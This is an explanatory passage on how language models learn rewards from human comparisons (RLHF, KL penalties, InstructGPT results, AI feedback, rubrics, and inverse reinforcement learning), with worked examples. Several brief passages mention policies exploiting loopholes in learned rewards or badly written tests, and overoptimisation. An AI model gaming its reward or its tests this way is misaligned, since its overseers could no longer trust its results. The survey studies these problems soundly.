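A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, and its final layer turns that list into a score for every possible next token. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of GPT-2 in which the list has 1,280 numbers and there are 50,257 possible tokens. To build a reward model, developers replace the final layer with one that outputs a single number, a weighted sum of the numbers in the list. The new layer's weights start at random, while the rest of the network keeps what it learned about language. They then train the whole network on human judgments.

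Liu and colleagues point out that if training changed only the new weights, it would be logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the differences between two responses' lists of numbers. The reward would then be a weighted sum of features, like Abbeel and Ng's, but the features would come from pretraining instead of a hand-written list. In practice, training on comparisons changes the features as well as the weights.

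The reward model takes the prompt and the finished response as input and gives one score for the whole response, so the score does not show which sentence was responsible for it. The reward model can be smaller than the policy it trains. Ouyang and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) even for a policy with 175 billion, because this saved computing and because training was sometimes unstable with larger reward models.

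### Learning from rankings

Labellers spend much of their time reading the prompt, so asking them about several responses at once saves time. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four responses, after finding in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale. Ouyang and colleagues asked for a full ranking, which gives a comparison for every pair of responses. Ranking 4 responses gives 6 comparisons, and ranking 9 gives 36.

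The training loss applies the Bradley-Terry model to each pair and averages the results:

loss = average over pairs of −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the response that the labeller ranked higher, y₂ is the other response, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. The formula is the same as the one for video clips, but written in terms of this difference.

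Suppose a labeller ranks four responses, and the reward model gives them scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the same order. Three pairs differ by 1 point, and each contributes a loss of 0.31. Two pairs differ by 2 points and contribute 0.13 each, and the last pair differs by 3 and contributes 0.05. The average loss is about 0.21. If the labeller had ranked the bottom two responses the other way round, that pair would contribute 1.31 and the average would be about 0.37. Training would then push those two scores closer together and eventually reverse their order.

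Comparisons from one ranking are closely related. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, learning peculiarities of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass could use it for eight separate updates. Ouyang and colleagues solved the overfitting by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, which also saved computing because the network had to read each response only once.

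InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of other labellers. Two labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. The models therefore predicted a labeller's choice roughly as well as a second labeller would have, but they were still wrong more than a quarter of the time.

### Reward minus a penalty

The third stage could simply look for the policy with the highest expected reward. As in the Atari experiments with frozen reward models, though, the policy might find loopholes in the learned reward. Developers therefore subtract a penalty:

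objective = expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is computed by sampling many responses from the policy, dividing the policy's probability for each response by the reference policy's, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

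Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, and it stops the policy from settling on a single way of responding. Ziegler and colleagues had a third reason for using the penalty in their writing tasks. Their labellers judged only style, and the penalty was supposed to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reference policy therefore partly defined good writing in those tasks.

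All three projects used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and PPO raises the probability of responses that received more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that received less. A second network, the value function, estimates the expected reward. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in one update, which makes training more stable.

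Each response is a complete episode, which the reward model scores once, at the end. Unlike a cloned model, the policy trains on text it wrote itself, a difference that Stiennon and colleagues expect to matter most for long texts.

### What the best policy looks like

The objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues state and Liu and colleagues write out in full:

best policy's probability of a response = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

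As in Ziebart and colleagues' formula, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, the rewards are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The numerator for the first response is 0.8 × exp(0), or 0.8, and the numerator for the second is 0.2 × exp(2), or about 1.48. Dividing each numerator by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65.

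Comparing values of the objective shows why the best policy stops there. The reference policy has an expected reward of 0.2 and no penalty, for a total of 0.2. Always giving the second response raises the reward to 1, but it also brings a divergence of 1.61 and a penalty of 0.80, so the total is slightly lower than the reference policy's. The mixture of 0.35 and 0.65 has an expected reward of 0.65 and a penalty of 0.24, for a total of 0.41.

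With β at 0.1, exp(reward / β) for the second response is about 22,000, and the response's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.9998. With β at 5, the probability rises only to 0.23. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so the value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

Because the formula multiplies everything else by the reference probability, the best policy never gives a response that the reference policy would never give, however high the reward. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but a low reference probability still has a strong effect. Suppose the reference policy makes one response a million times less likely than another. For the best policy to make them equally likely, the first needs a reward 6.9 points higher when β is 0.5, or 1.4 points higher when β is 0.1. Reinforcement learning with this penalty therefore reweights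 what the cloned model already tends to write.

If β is 1 and the reference policy treats all responses as equally likely, the formula becomes Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy distribution. They used it to describe how a person with a given reward behaves, whereas here it describes the policy that training aims for. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves the formula for the reward, so it doesn't need a separate reward model.

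Actual training only approximates this solution. Ziegler and colleagues tested how closely by replacing the human labeller with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, which always chose the continuation it rated most positive. They estimated the best policy by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and weighting each by exp(reward / β). After two million training continuations, the trained policies still fell well short of this estimate, although longer training closed most of the gap.

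### Style and summaries in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. For the writing tasks, the model first trained on books and then learned to extend excerpts from them with 24-token continuations. Labellers chose the most positive and happy of four continuations in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. The reference policy was the model trained on books, and no one wrote demonstrations of the desired style.

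With 5,000 human choices for each task, people preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for positive style and 86% for descriptive style. Using 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement. For positive style, people also preferred the model trained on 5,000 human choices to one trained on the Amazon classifier's scores 77% of the time, even though the classifier measured something close to what the researchers had asked for.

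They adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near 10 for positive style and near 6 for descriptive style. Over 24 tokens, a divergence of 10 means the policy typically gave each token it chose about 1.5 times the probability that the reference policy gave it. Small changes in token probabilities were therefore enough to change the style of a passage.

Summarization was harder, and the researchers collected 60,000 choices for each of two sources, posts from the website Reddit and news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Labellers preferred the policy trained on these choices to a model trained only on human-written summaries for 97% of the Reddit posts and 80% of the news articles. They also preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

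The policy had mostly learned to copy, so these figures are weaker evidence than they appear that judgments can take a learner past its demonstrators. Whole sentences copied from the source made up 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% in its news summaries. Labellers preferred the source's first three sentences to the policy's summary for 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles, and to the human-written summary for 97% and 89%.

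Copying has an advantage because copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each source, 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the model trained on demonstrations. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying.

But accuracy does not fully explain why people preferred copied text to the human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the labellers were judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. Labellers could work faster by relying on whether a sentence appeared in the source. Ziegler and colleagues also warn against using the same labellers to train a model and to evaluate it, because the evaluation then shows only that the model satisfies those labellers.

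Ziegler and colleagues collected judgments continuously while the policy trained. For Reddit posts, people preferred the resulting summaries about two-thirds of the time over those from a policy trained only on judgments collected at the start. But continuous collection made it hard to check labellers' work, and some poor judgments entered the training data before anyone noticed. The researchers recommended working in batches instead, collecting a set of judgments, training on it and then collecting more on the new policy's output.

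### Summaries that beat human ones in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues followed that advice. They sent labellers large batches of comparisons, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. As a result, labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

The task was again to summarise Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues kept 123,169 posts whose writers had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, and held back about 5% of them for testing. Models trained on these summaries served as the starting policy and the baseline. The researchers then collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries, trained reward models on them, and optimised the policy using PPO with a KL penalty.

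This design was meant to correct a fault in cloning. Stiennon and colleagues explain that a model trained to predict human text is penalised for choosing the wrong synonym much as it is for inventing a fact. A reward model can learn that inventing a fact is worse, provided that labellers judge it that way.

Labellers chose between each model's summaries and those written by the posts' authors. They preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on demonstrations. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than both. When labellers scored overall quality from 1 to 7, they gave its summaries the top score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the authors' summaries and 20% for a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations.

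Part of the gain came from feedback training making the summaries longer, which let them include more. Correcting for length lowered the feedback models' win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, but the larger model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over the cloned model of the same size.

The feedback models also did well on news articles, although they had trained only on Reddit posts. The larger one nearly matched a model of the same size that had trained on human-written news summaries, though its summaries used about half as many tokens. This suggests that the reward model had learned something about summaries in general.

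Other tests examined the reward model directly. When labellers made small edits to improve summaries, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the researchers swapped which person did what in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It did worse on improvements that made a summary shorter, scoring the shorter version higher 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Training too hard against an earlier reward model eventually made the summaries worse, a problem known as overoptimisation.

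These results are better evidence than the 2019 ones that a model can surpass its demonstrators by learning from judgments. But the demonstrators were ordinary Reddit users summarising their own posts, and better writers would have been harder to beat. The comparison with cloning is also uneven, because collecting the judgments took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge they could not afford to test what a similar investment in high-quality demonstrations would have achieved.

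### InstructGPT in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to the wide range of tasks that OpenAI's customers requested. Writing tasks such as stories and advertisements made up 45.6% of the prompts, and the rest included questions, brainstorming and conversation. The researchers trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and tested them on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training.

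Labellers preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, the same network without this training, 85% of the time. They even preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the largest GPT-3. These comparisons combine the effects of demonstrations and feedback, so to isolate the effect of feedback, Ouyang and colleagues compared the largest InstructGPT with a model of the same size whose training had stopped after the first stage. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's responses 73.4% of the time.

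Some of that advantage may come from additional human work rather than better training. The cloned model learned from about 12,700 demonstrations, while InstructGPT also used rankings for about 33,200 prompts. The demonstrations were also short. Those written for labellers' own prompts averaged 38 tokens, and half were no longer than 18, so they gave the model little practice at longer writing such as stories. The experiment shows that adding rankings and reinforcement learning to these demonstrations helped a great deal, but not how a cloned model would have done with more or longer demonstrations.

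The gains were also uneven. On tasks that required using only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On a test of toxic language, however, the cloned model was the least toxic, but also the least preferred. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have been giving very short or broken responses.

Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. A stronger KL penalty did not fully solve this and lowered the reward considerably. Mixing in some of the original pretraining, next-token prediction on ordinary text, worked better. It reversed most of the losses without making labellers like the responses less. The finished InstructGPT models therefore still relied on imitation in two ways during their final stage of training: they were penalised for moving away from the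 cloned model, and they continued to be trained to predict human text.

Reinforcement learning for the largest model took about 12 times as much computing as supervised fine-tuning, but less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

### Rewards from AI judges, rubrics and automatic checks

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and developers now have several other sources of reward. Liu and colleagues list AI feedback and verifiable rewards among the recent extensions of RLHF. Researchers also use rubrics and reward models that write out their reasoning. These sources differ in how much they depend on a model of human judgment.

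**AI feedback.** A language model can take the human labeller's place. It reads a prompt, two responses and a written principle, then chooses the response that better follows the principle. For example, the principle may say to prefer the response that is less likely to help someone commit a crime. The model's choices can train a reward model as human choices do. Anthropic introduced one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. It used AI choices to teach harmlessness but still used human comparisons to teach helpfulness.

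People write the principles, but the AI judge decides how they apply to each case. The judge learned from human text and has often had RLHF training itself, so its choices reflect human judgment indirectly. A reward model trained on those choices is, strictly speaking, a model of the judge. If the judge consistently misreads a principle, the reward model will learn the misreading.

An ordinary reward model outputs only a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an evaluation of the response before giving a verdict. Writing the evaluation changes how the model reaches its score but not where its training signal comes from, so if it learns to match human comparisons, it is still a model of human judgment.

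People can inspect a written evaluation more easily than a single number, but a reward model that writes one can still reach the labeller's verdict through a poor argument. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore proposes supervising the evaluation process as well as the verdict.

A rubric lists what a good response should contain, often with a weight for each item. A judge, usually a language model, rates the response on every item, and the weighted average becomes the reward. Rubrics are useful for tasks where no program can check whether a response is right. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses expert-guided rubrics for such tasks, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) specifies what to reward for each prompt separately.

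An expert who writes a rubric puts human judgment into explicit rules, so nobody has to infer it from comparisons. The rubric resembles Abbeel and Ng's weighted sum of features, except that someone has written the features in words and chosen the weights, which brings back the old difficulty of setting weights by hand.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a language model to write rubrics for scoring research reports. The training data consists of pairs of reports on the same question, labeled with which one people preferred. The model writes a rubric for the question, and the system uses that rubric to score both reports. The model receives a reward when the rubric ranks the preferred report higher.

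For example, suppose a rubric gives a weight of 3 to supporting claims with evidence and 1 to readability. The first report scores 0.9 for evidence and 0.4 for readability, and the second scores 0.5 and 0.8. The weighted averages are about 0.78 and 0.58, so the first report ranks higher. With the weights reversed, the averages would be about 0.53 and 0.73, and the second would rank higher. The human comparison of the two reports shows which rubric is better.

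In training, the rubric writer also receives a penalty of 1 for a rubric in the wrong format and a quality rating from another language model. Unlike the first signal, these two do not come directly from human comparisons of reports. The finished rubrics then supply the reward for a second policy, which searches for information and writes reports. Human comparisons therefore shape this reward indirectly, through rubrics that people can read.

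For some tasks, a program can check whether a response is correct, either by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer or by running code on a set of tests. Researchers call the rewards from such checks verifiable rewards. DeepSeek used them, together with a check of the response's format, to train its reasoning model R1-Zero in 2025 without a learned reward model.

Automatic checking is the only one of these sources that contains no model of human judgment. It plays the same role as the true score in the Atari experiments. People still decide which problems to set and what counts as passing, and a policy can exploit a badly written test just as it can exploit a flaw in a reward model. Automatic checks also miss much of what users care about. Tests can check whether a program gives the right output, but not whether the explanation that comes with it would make sense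 to a beginner.

Human comparisons remain most useful for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, clarity and helpfulness. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still treated a reward model trained on human comparisons as the standard method, and the work on research reports shows that such comparisons can also train a system that writes rubrics. It is harder to tell how much of any commercial chatbot's reward still comes from people, because a developer can combine several sources, such as automatic checks for mathematics and a reward model for conversation, and may not use the methods that have been published.

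People also compare responses to evaluate finished models. In "arena" evaluations, users choose between responses from two models, and the Bradley-Terry model can turn their choices into ratings. People may therefore still judge a system by their preferences even if it was trained entirely on automatic checks.

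## The view that learning from feedback is still inverse reinforcement learning

Some researchers regard RLHF as inverse reinforcement learning with a different kind of evidence. It still infers a reward from what a person does, in this case choosing between two examples of the machine's behaviour.

The formulas support this view, because the maximum-entropy model of demonstrations and the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons have the same exponential form. The first describes a noisy choice among all possible trajectories, and the second describes a noisy choice between two.

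Suppose a task has three possible trajectories, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these rewards are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. A demonstrator therefore produces the three trajectories with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the same person instead watches the first two trajectories and says which is better, the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that they choose the first at 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. The first trajectory also makes up 73% of the demonstrations that show either of these two.

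A comparison is like a demonstration in which the person has only two options, so a learner can fit one reward to both kinds of data. This works only if the person has the same reward in mind and chooses equally reliably in both cases. The odds of choosing one trajectory over another must also not depend on which other trajectories are available.

### Reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this idea to many other things people do around robots. They call a piece of feedback a reward-rational choice if it can be modelled as picking, more or less reliably, the option with the highest reward. To interpret the feedback, a designer has to specify the set of options the person had and what robot behaviour each option stands for. The model is then:

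P(option) = exp(k × reward of its behaviour) / sum of the same expression over all options

The number k measures how reliably the person chooses. At 0 they choose at random, and at 1 the formula gives the probabilities above. With k at 3, the demonstrator in the example would produce the best trajectory 95% of the time.

For demonstrations and comparisons, each option is already a trajectory, but other feedback takes more interpretation. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it alone, so the robot can infer that standing still was better than what it was about to do. Not moving at all would satisfy the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted that would have said so. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people praise and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it. They therefore treat a punishment as a choice of the expected behaviour over the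 actual one, which fits the finding that trainers praise an action less as the learner improves.

A learner can combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, provided the choices are independent once the reward is known. Suppose the rewards of the three trajectories are either 2, 1 and 0 or the reverse, and the learner initially considers both equally likely. A demonstration of the first trajectory has probability 0.67 under the first set of rewards and 0.09 under the second. A comparison that favours the first trajectory over the second has probability 0.73 under the first set and 0.27 under the second. After seeing both, the learner gives the first set a probability of about 0.95.

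Each kind of feedback can have its own k, so the model allows for people who judge more reliably than they perform. A robot can also use the model to decide which kind of feedback to request. In the simulated environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were the most informative at first, and comparisons became more informative later. DemPref and language-model developers use the same order.

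The model's generality also makes it weak evidence about how people really choose. A designer who can choose the options and their meanings can use the model to describe a great deal of behaviour. Jeon and colleagues had to modify some earlier methods slightly to make them fit, and they don't expect the model to cover every type of feedback.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe two problems with using ordinary IRL to build a helpful machine. The first is that a robot that adopts a person's reward as its own might learn to seek coffee for itself instead of bringing it to the person. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal to maximize the person's reward. The harder problem is that IRL assumes the person does the task as well as possible. Someone who makes coffee efficiently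 while a robot watches teaches it poorly, because they won't show it where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long.

The proposed alternative is a game between a person and a robot. At each step, both see the current state and act, and both receive the same reward, which depends on something only the person knows. The robot starts with probabilities for what that might be and updates them as it watches the person. Because they share the reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, even though neither is an explicit goal.

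In one example, a person makes two office supplies, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot working alone makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48, but the robot initially considers every split of value between the two equally likely. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would learn only that paperclips are worth more than staples, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, their two items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that expects to be taught can infer that paperclips and staples are worth nearly the same and make 50 of each, worth 50.

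Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that classic inverse reinforcement learning is the robot's best response to a person who acts as an expert would when working alone. They also prove that this pair of strategies is generally not optimal, so designers should expect people to depart from expert behaviour to teach the robot.

Such games are hard to solve. The 2016 paper shows that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and the probabilities it assigns to the possible rewards, which turns the game into a planning problem for a single agent. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the complexity of that problem by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person is rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the person taught and the robot interpreted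 the person's actions as teaching.

Christiano and colleagues say their 2017 method could be seen as an instance of the cooperative IRL game in which the person can act only by stating preferences. Cooperative IRL describes the aim of RLHF better than its procedure, because RLHF fits the rules of the game but falls short of optimal play. Labellers say which response is better without considering which answer would teach the reward model most. A standard reward model also gives a single score instead of keeping probabilities for several possible reward functions, and the policy trains on that score as if it were correct.

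### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse Q-learning

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision problem in which only the reward is missing, so developers have to construct it from data. IRL addresses this situation, and the paper reviews reward modelling for language models from that perspective.

Their own classification of methods nevertheless lists preference-based reinforcement learning, including RLHF, separately from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Both learn a reward, but preference-based methods use preferences while IRL uses records of behaviour. Whether RLHF counts as IRL therefore depends partly on whether choosing between two responses counts as behaviour.

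Supervised fine-tuning is usually classed as imitation. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue that it is also a special case of IRL and that a fine-tuned model contains an implicit reward for every token.

Their proof uses inverse soft Q-learning, an IRL method that Garg and colleagues published in 2021. The method learns a function Q, which scores each possible next token by its immediate reward plus the value of what can follow. The value of a text, V, is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over all possible next tokens. Two relations follow:

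log-probability of a token = Q − V of the text before it

reward of a token = Q − V of the text after it

The method looks for the Q that maximizes the total reward of the demonstrated responses minus V of their prompts. It must subtract V because otherwise it could raise every score without learning anything.

Suppose a demonstrated response has two tokens. V is 5 for the prompt, 3 after the first token and 0 at the end, and the tokens' Q values are 4.5 and 2.8. The rewards are 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 and 2.8 − 0 = 2.8, for a total of 4.3. Subtracting the prompt's V of 5 leaves −0.7. The tokens' log-probabilities are 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 and 2.8 − 3 = −0.2, which also total −0.7.

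The two totals always match because V of each intermediate text is subtracted once and added once. The method therefore maximises the log-probability of the demonstrated responses, as supervised fine-tuning does.

The result assumes that adding a token has only one possible outcome, that later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and that V is zero once the response ends. The policy must have the exponential form above, which a language model's output layer already gives it. The result also assumes no additional penalty on the reward function.

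That last condition conflicts with another theorem in the same paper. Li and colleagues prove that an error in the policy leads to at most a proportionate error in the recovered reward, but only with a penalty that curves steeply enough. The guarantee weakens as the penalty weakens. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case in which fine-tuning and inverse Q-learning are the same.

The equivalence also provides less new information than it may seem to. In the example, the total reward of any response to the prompt is its log-probability plus 5, so the implicit reward ranks responses by how likely the fine-tuned model is to write them. Reinforcement learning that maximised this reward together with the entropy term the theory assumes would reproduce the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning also does not determine how the total reward is divided among the tokens, so any improvement has to come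 from something added to the equivalence.

### RLHF as imitation of the chosen responses

*On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues, conversely, that RLHF implicitly imitates the responses labellers chose.

They start with the formula for RLHF's best policy, reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z, with β at 1. To clone the chosen responses, one would adjust the reward until this policy made them as probable as possible. Apart from a constant, the loss for each chosen response is then:

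loss = −reward of the chosen response + log Z

Z is the average of exp(reward) over every response the reference policy might write, which is too many to compute. Xiao and colleagues replace it with an average over the two responses in the comparison, giving each a weight of one half. The loss then equals the Bradley-Terry loss plus another constant. With rewards of 2 for the chosen response and 1 for the rejected one, the Bradley-Terry loss is −2 + log(exp(2) + exp(1)) = −log 0.73, or 0.31.

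The reward model now defines a policy, but sampling from it takes a lot of computation, so the reinforcement learning stage trains an ordinary language model to match it. Maximising reward minus the KL penalty is the same as minimising the divergence between the language model and that policy, so the two become identical if β is 1 and optimisation is perfect. On this account, RLHF imitates the chosen responses in two stages.

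Replacing all possible responses with just two is a strong assumption. It is exact only if the reference policy would write each of the two half the time. Suppose instead that it writes three responses equally often, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and that labellers compare each pair equally often. The first response wins 73% of its comparisons with the second and 88% of those with the third. The table compares the resulting mix of chosen responses with the policy that RLHF would produce from an accurate reward with β = 1.

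| Response | Reward | Share of chosen responses | Probability after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Second | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Third | 0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

A perfect imitator of the chosen responses would reproduce the third column. RLHF favours the best response more strongly because the reward model learns how good each response is, whereas how often a response is chosen also depends on which responses it was compared with. The third response is chosen 13% of the time partly because it is sometimes compared only with the second.

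Xiao and colleagues argue that cloning the chosen responses works less well than RLHF, though both aim at the same policy, because the two would agree only with complete data and unlimited computing power. In practice, cloning spreads probability over everything in the data, while RLHF concentrates it on responses with high rewards. In the example, the two methods disagree even with unlimited data, which suggests a further reason for the gap.

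### Learning a reward from demonstrations alone

If demonstrations are evidence about a reward, developers should be able to learn a useful reward without comparisons. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier et al., 2024) applied inverse soft Q-learning to language models. Three methods from 2025 show what a learned reward can add to supervised fine-tuning, but they were tested only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

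Li and colleagues turn their theoretical result into a training method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, which compares the fine-tuned model with a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. A token's reward is its log-probability under the final model minus that under the halfway copy. A token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a reward of 0.69, and one whose probability fell from 0.4 to 0.2 gets −0.69. The model then writes its own responses, and reinforcement learning makes the tokens that lead to high total rewards more likely. In effect, this pushes the model further in the direction it moved during the second half of fine-tuning.

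The reward can locate a mistake within a response. In a problem about overtime paid at 1.2 times the normal rate, the researchers changed 1.2 to 2.2 in the model's correct working. The incorrect "2" received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens barely changed.

They tested the method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, on four pretrained models with 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a dataset that includes many responses written by other language models. GPT-4o compared the models' responses with those produced by ordinary fine-tuning on three sets of prompts. Across the twelve tests, it chose the Dense-Path REINFORCE responses between 55.2% and 66.8% of the time. SPIN and GSIL, two other methods that learn only from demonstrations, scored between 51.4% and 61.0%, and both scored lower than Dense-Path REINFORCE in every test.

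The gains depended on the comparison with the halfway copy. When Li and colleagues instead used the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities directly as the reward, which follows most directly from the equivalence, the trained model did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in eleven of the twelve tests. They explain that log-probabilities are never positive, so a model can raise its total by writing less.

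In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for the reward whose best policy makes the demonstrations most probable. They raise the reward of the demonstrations and lower the reward of the model's own responses until the two match, much as Ziebart and colleagues adjusted the weight on motorways. In practice, they pair each demonstration with a response from the current model, label the demonstration as the winner and train a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. They then train the policy on this reward and repeat the cycle.

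Their theory shows that a finite set of demonstrations gives a good estimate of the training objective if rewards and the reference policy's log-probabilities stay within fixed limits. The error shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of demonstrations. With 10,000 demonstrations, rewards between 0 and 10, and log-probabilities no lower than −100, the estimate is within about 1.5 of the true value with 95% probability. This bound applies to how well the reward explains the demonstrations, and people might still disagree with how the reward ranks other responses.

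In a test on summarising Reddit posts, a model with 1 billion parameters learned from 10,000 summaries by a model with 6.9 billion. Ordinary fine-tuning produced summaries that GPT-4o preferred to the larger model's 24% of the time, and the new method raised this to 33%. The learned reward also became better at predicting human comparisons it had not been trained on. But the larger model had been trained with RLHF, so its demonstrations already reflected human comparisons.

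A second test used UltraChat, a set of conversations, and a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. Two rounds of the method raised the model's average on six standard tests from 60.0% to 62.8% and its MT-Bench conversation score from 5.37 to 6.60 out of 10. SPIN reached 6.16 on MT-Bench after one round but fell to 3.29 after two.

The reward model's average score on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, rose from 55.9% to 69.8%. Its score for ordinary chat rose from 37.3% to 79.6%, but its safety score fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about what guessing would achieve. Demonstrations of helpful conversation may contain little information about which responses to a dangerous request are worse, although Zeng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

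*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) applies a similar idea to step-by-step solutions. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a classifier to tell good reasoning from bad and uses the classifier's scores to train the policy. This resembles generative adversarial imitation learning, but R-AIRL counts the model's own solution as good if its final answer matches the expert's, to stop the classifier from merely recognising the expert's style. The bad examples include the model's solutions with other answers and expert solutions with errors added.

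They tested R-AIRL on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems with human-written solutions, and on two sets with solutions written by language models, MMLU-Pro (scientific questions) and MedReason (clinical questions). They tried three versions of the reward, which scored every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved with a single response. The last column gives the highest score among the three versions.

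| Test | Model | Supervised fine-tuning | R-AIRL, last token only | R-AIRL, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3 4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3 4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
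| MedReason | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| MedReason | Qwen3 4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases, even without picking the best version for each case. The gains are about 14 to 16 points on GSM8K but at most 2.5 points on the other two tests, and each score is uncertain by about 2 points either way. The models had already learned to follow instructions before the experiment, and the main comparison leaves out their scores at that stage. Some of the lead on GSM8K could therefore come from fine-tuning making the models worse.

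Scoring every token was less stable. Qwen2.5 trained this way scored 38.4% on GSM8K, well below the result from fine-tuning. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that the classifier's mistakes on individual tokens make the reward too noisy to train on.

The reward was also useful after training. Using it to choose among 16 solutions from a model beat a random pick in 26 of 27 cases. The largest gain was 17.4 points, but it raised a weak Qwen2.5 model to only 55.7%. In another test, the researchers inserted one error into a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With Llama, that drop came within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance.

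### Where demonstrations and comparisons differ

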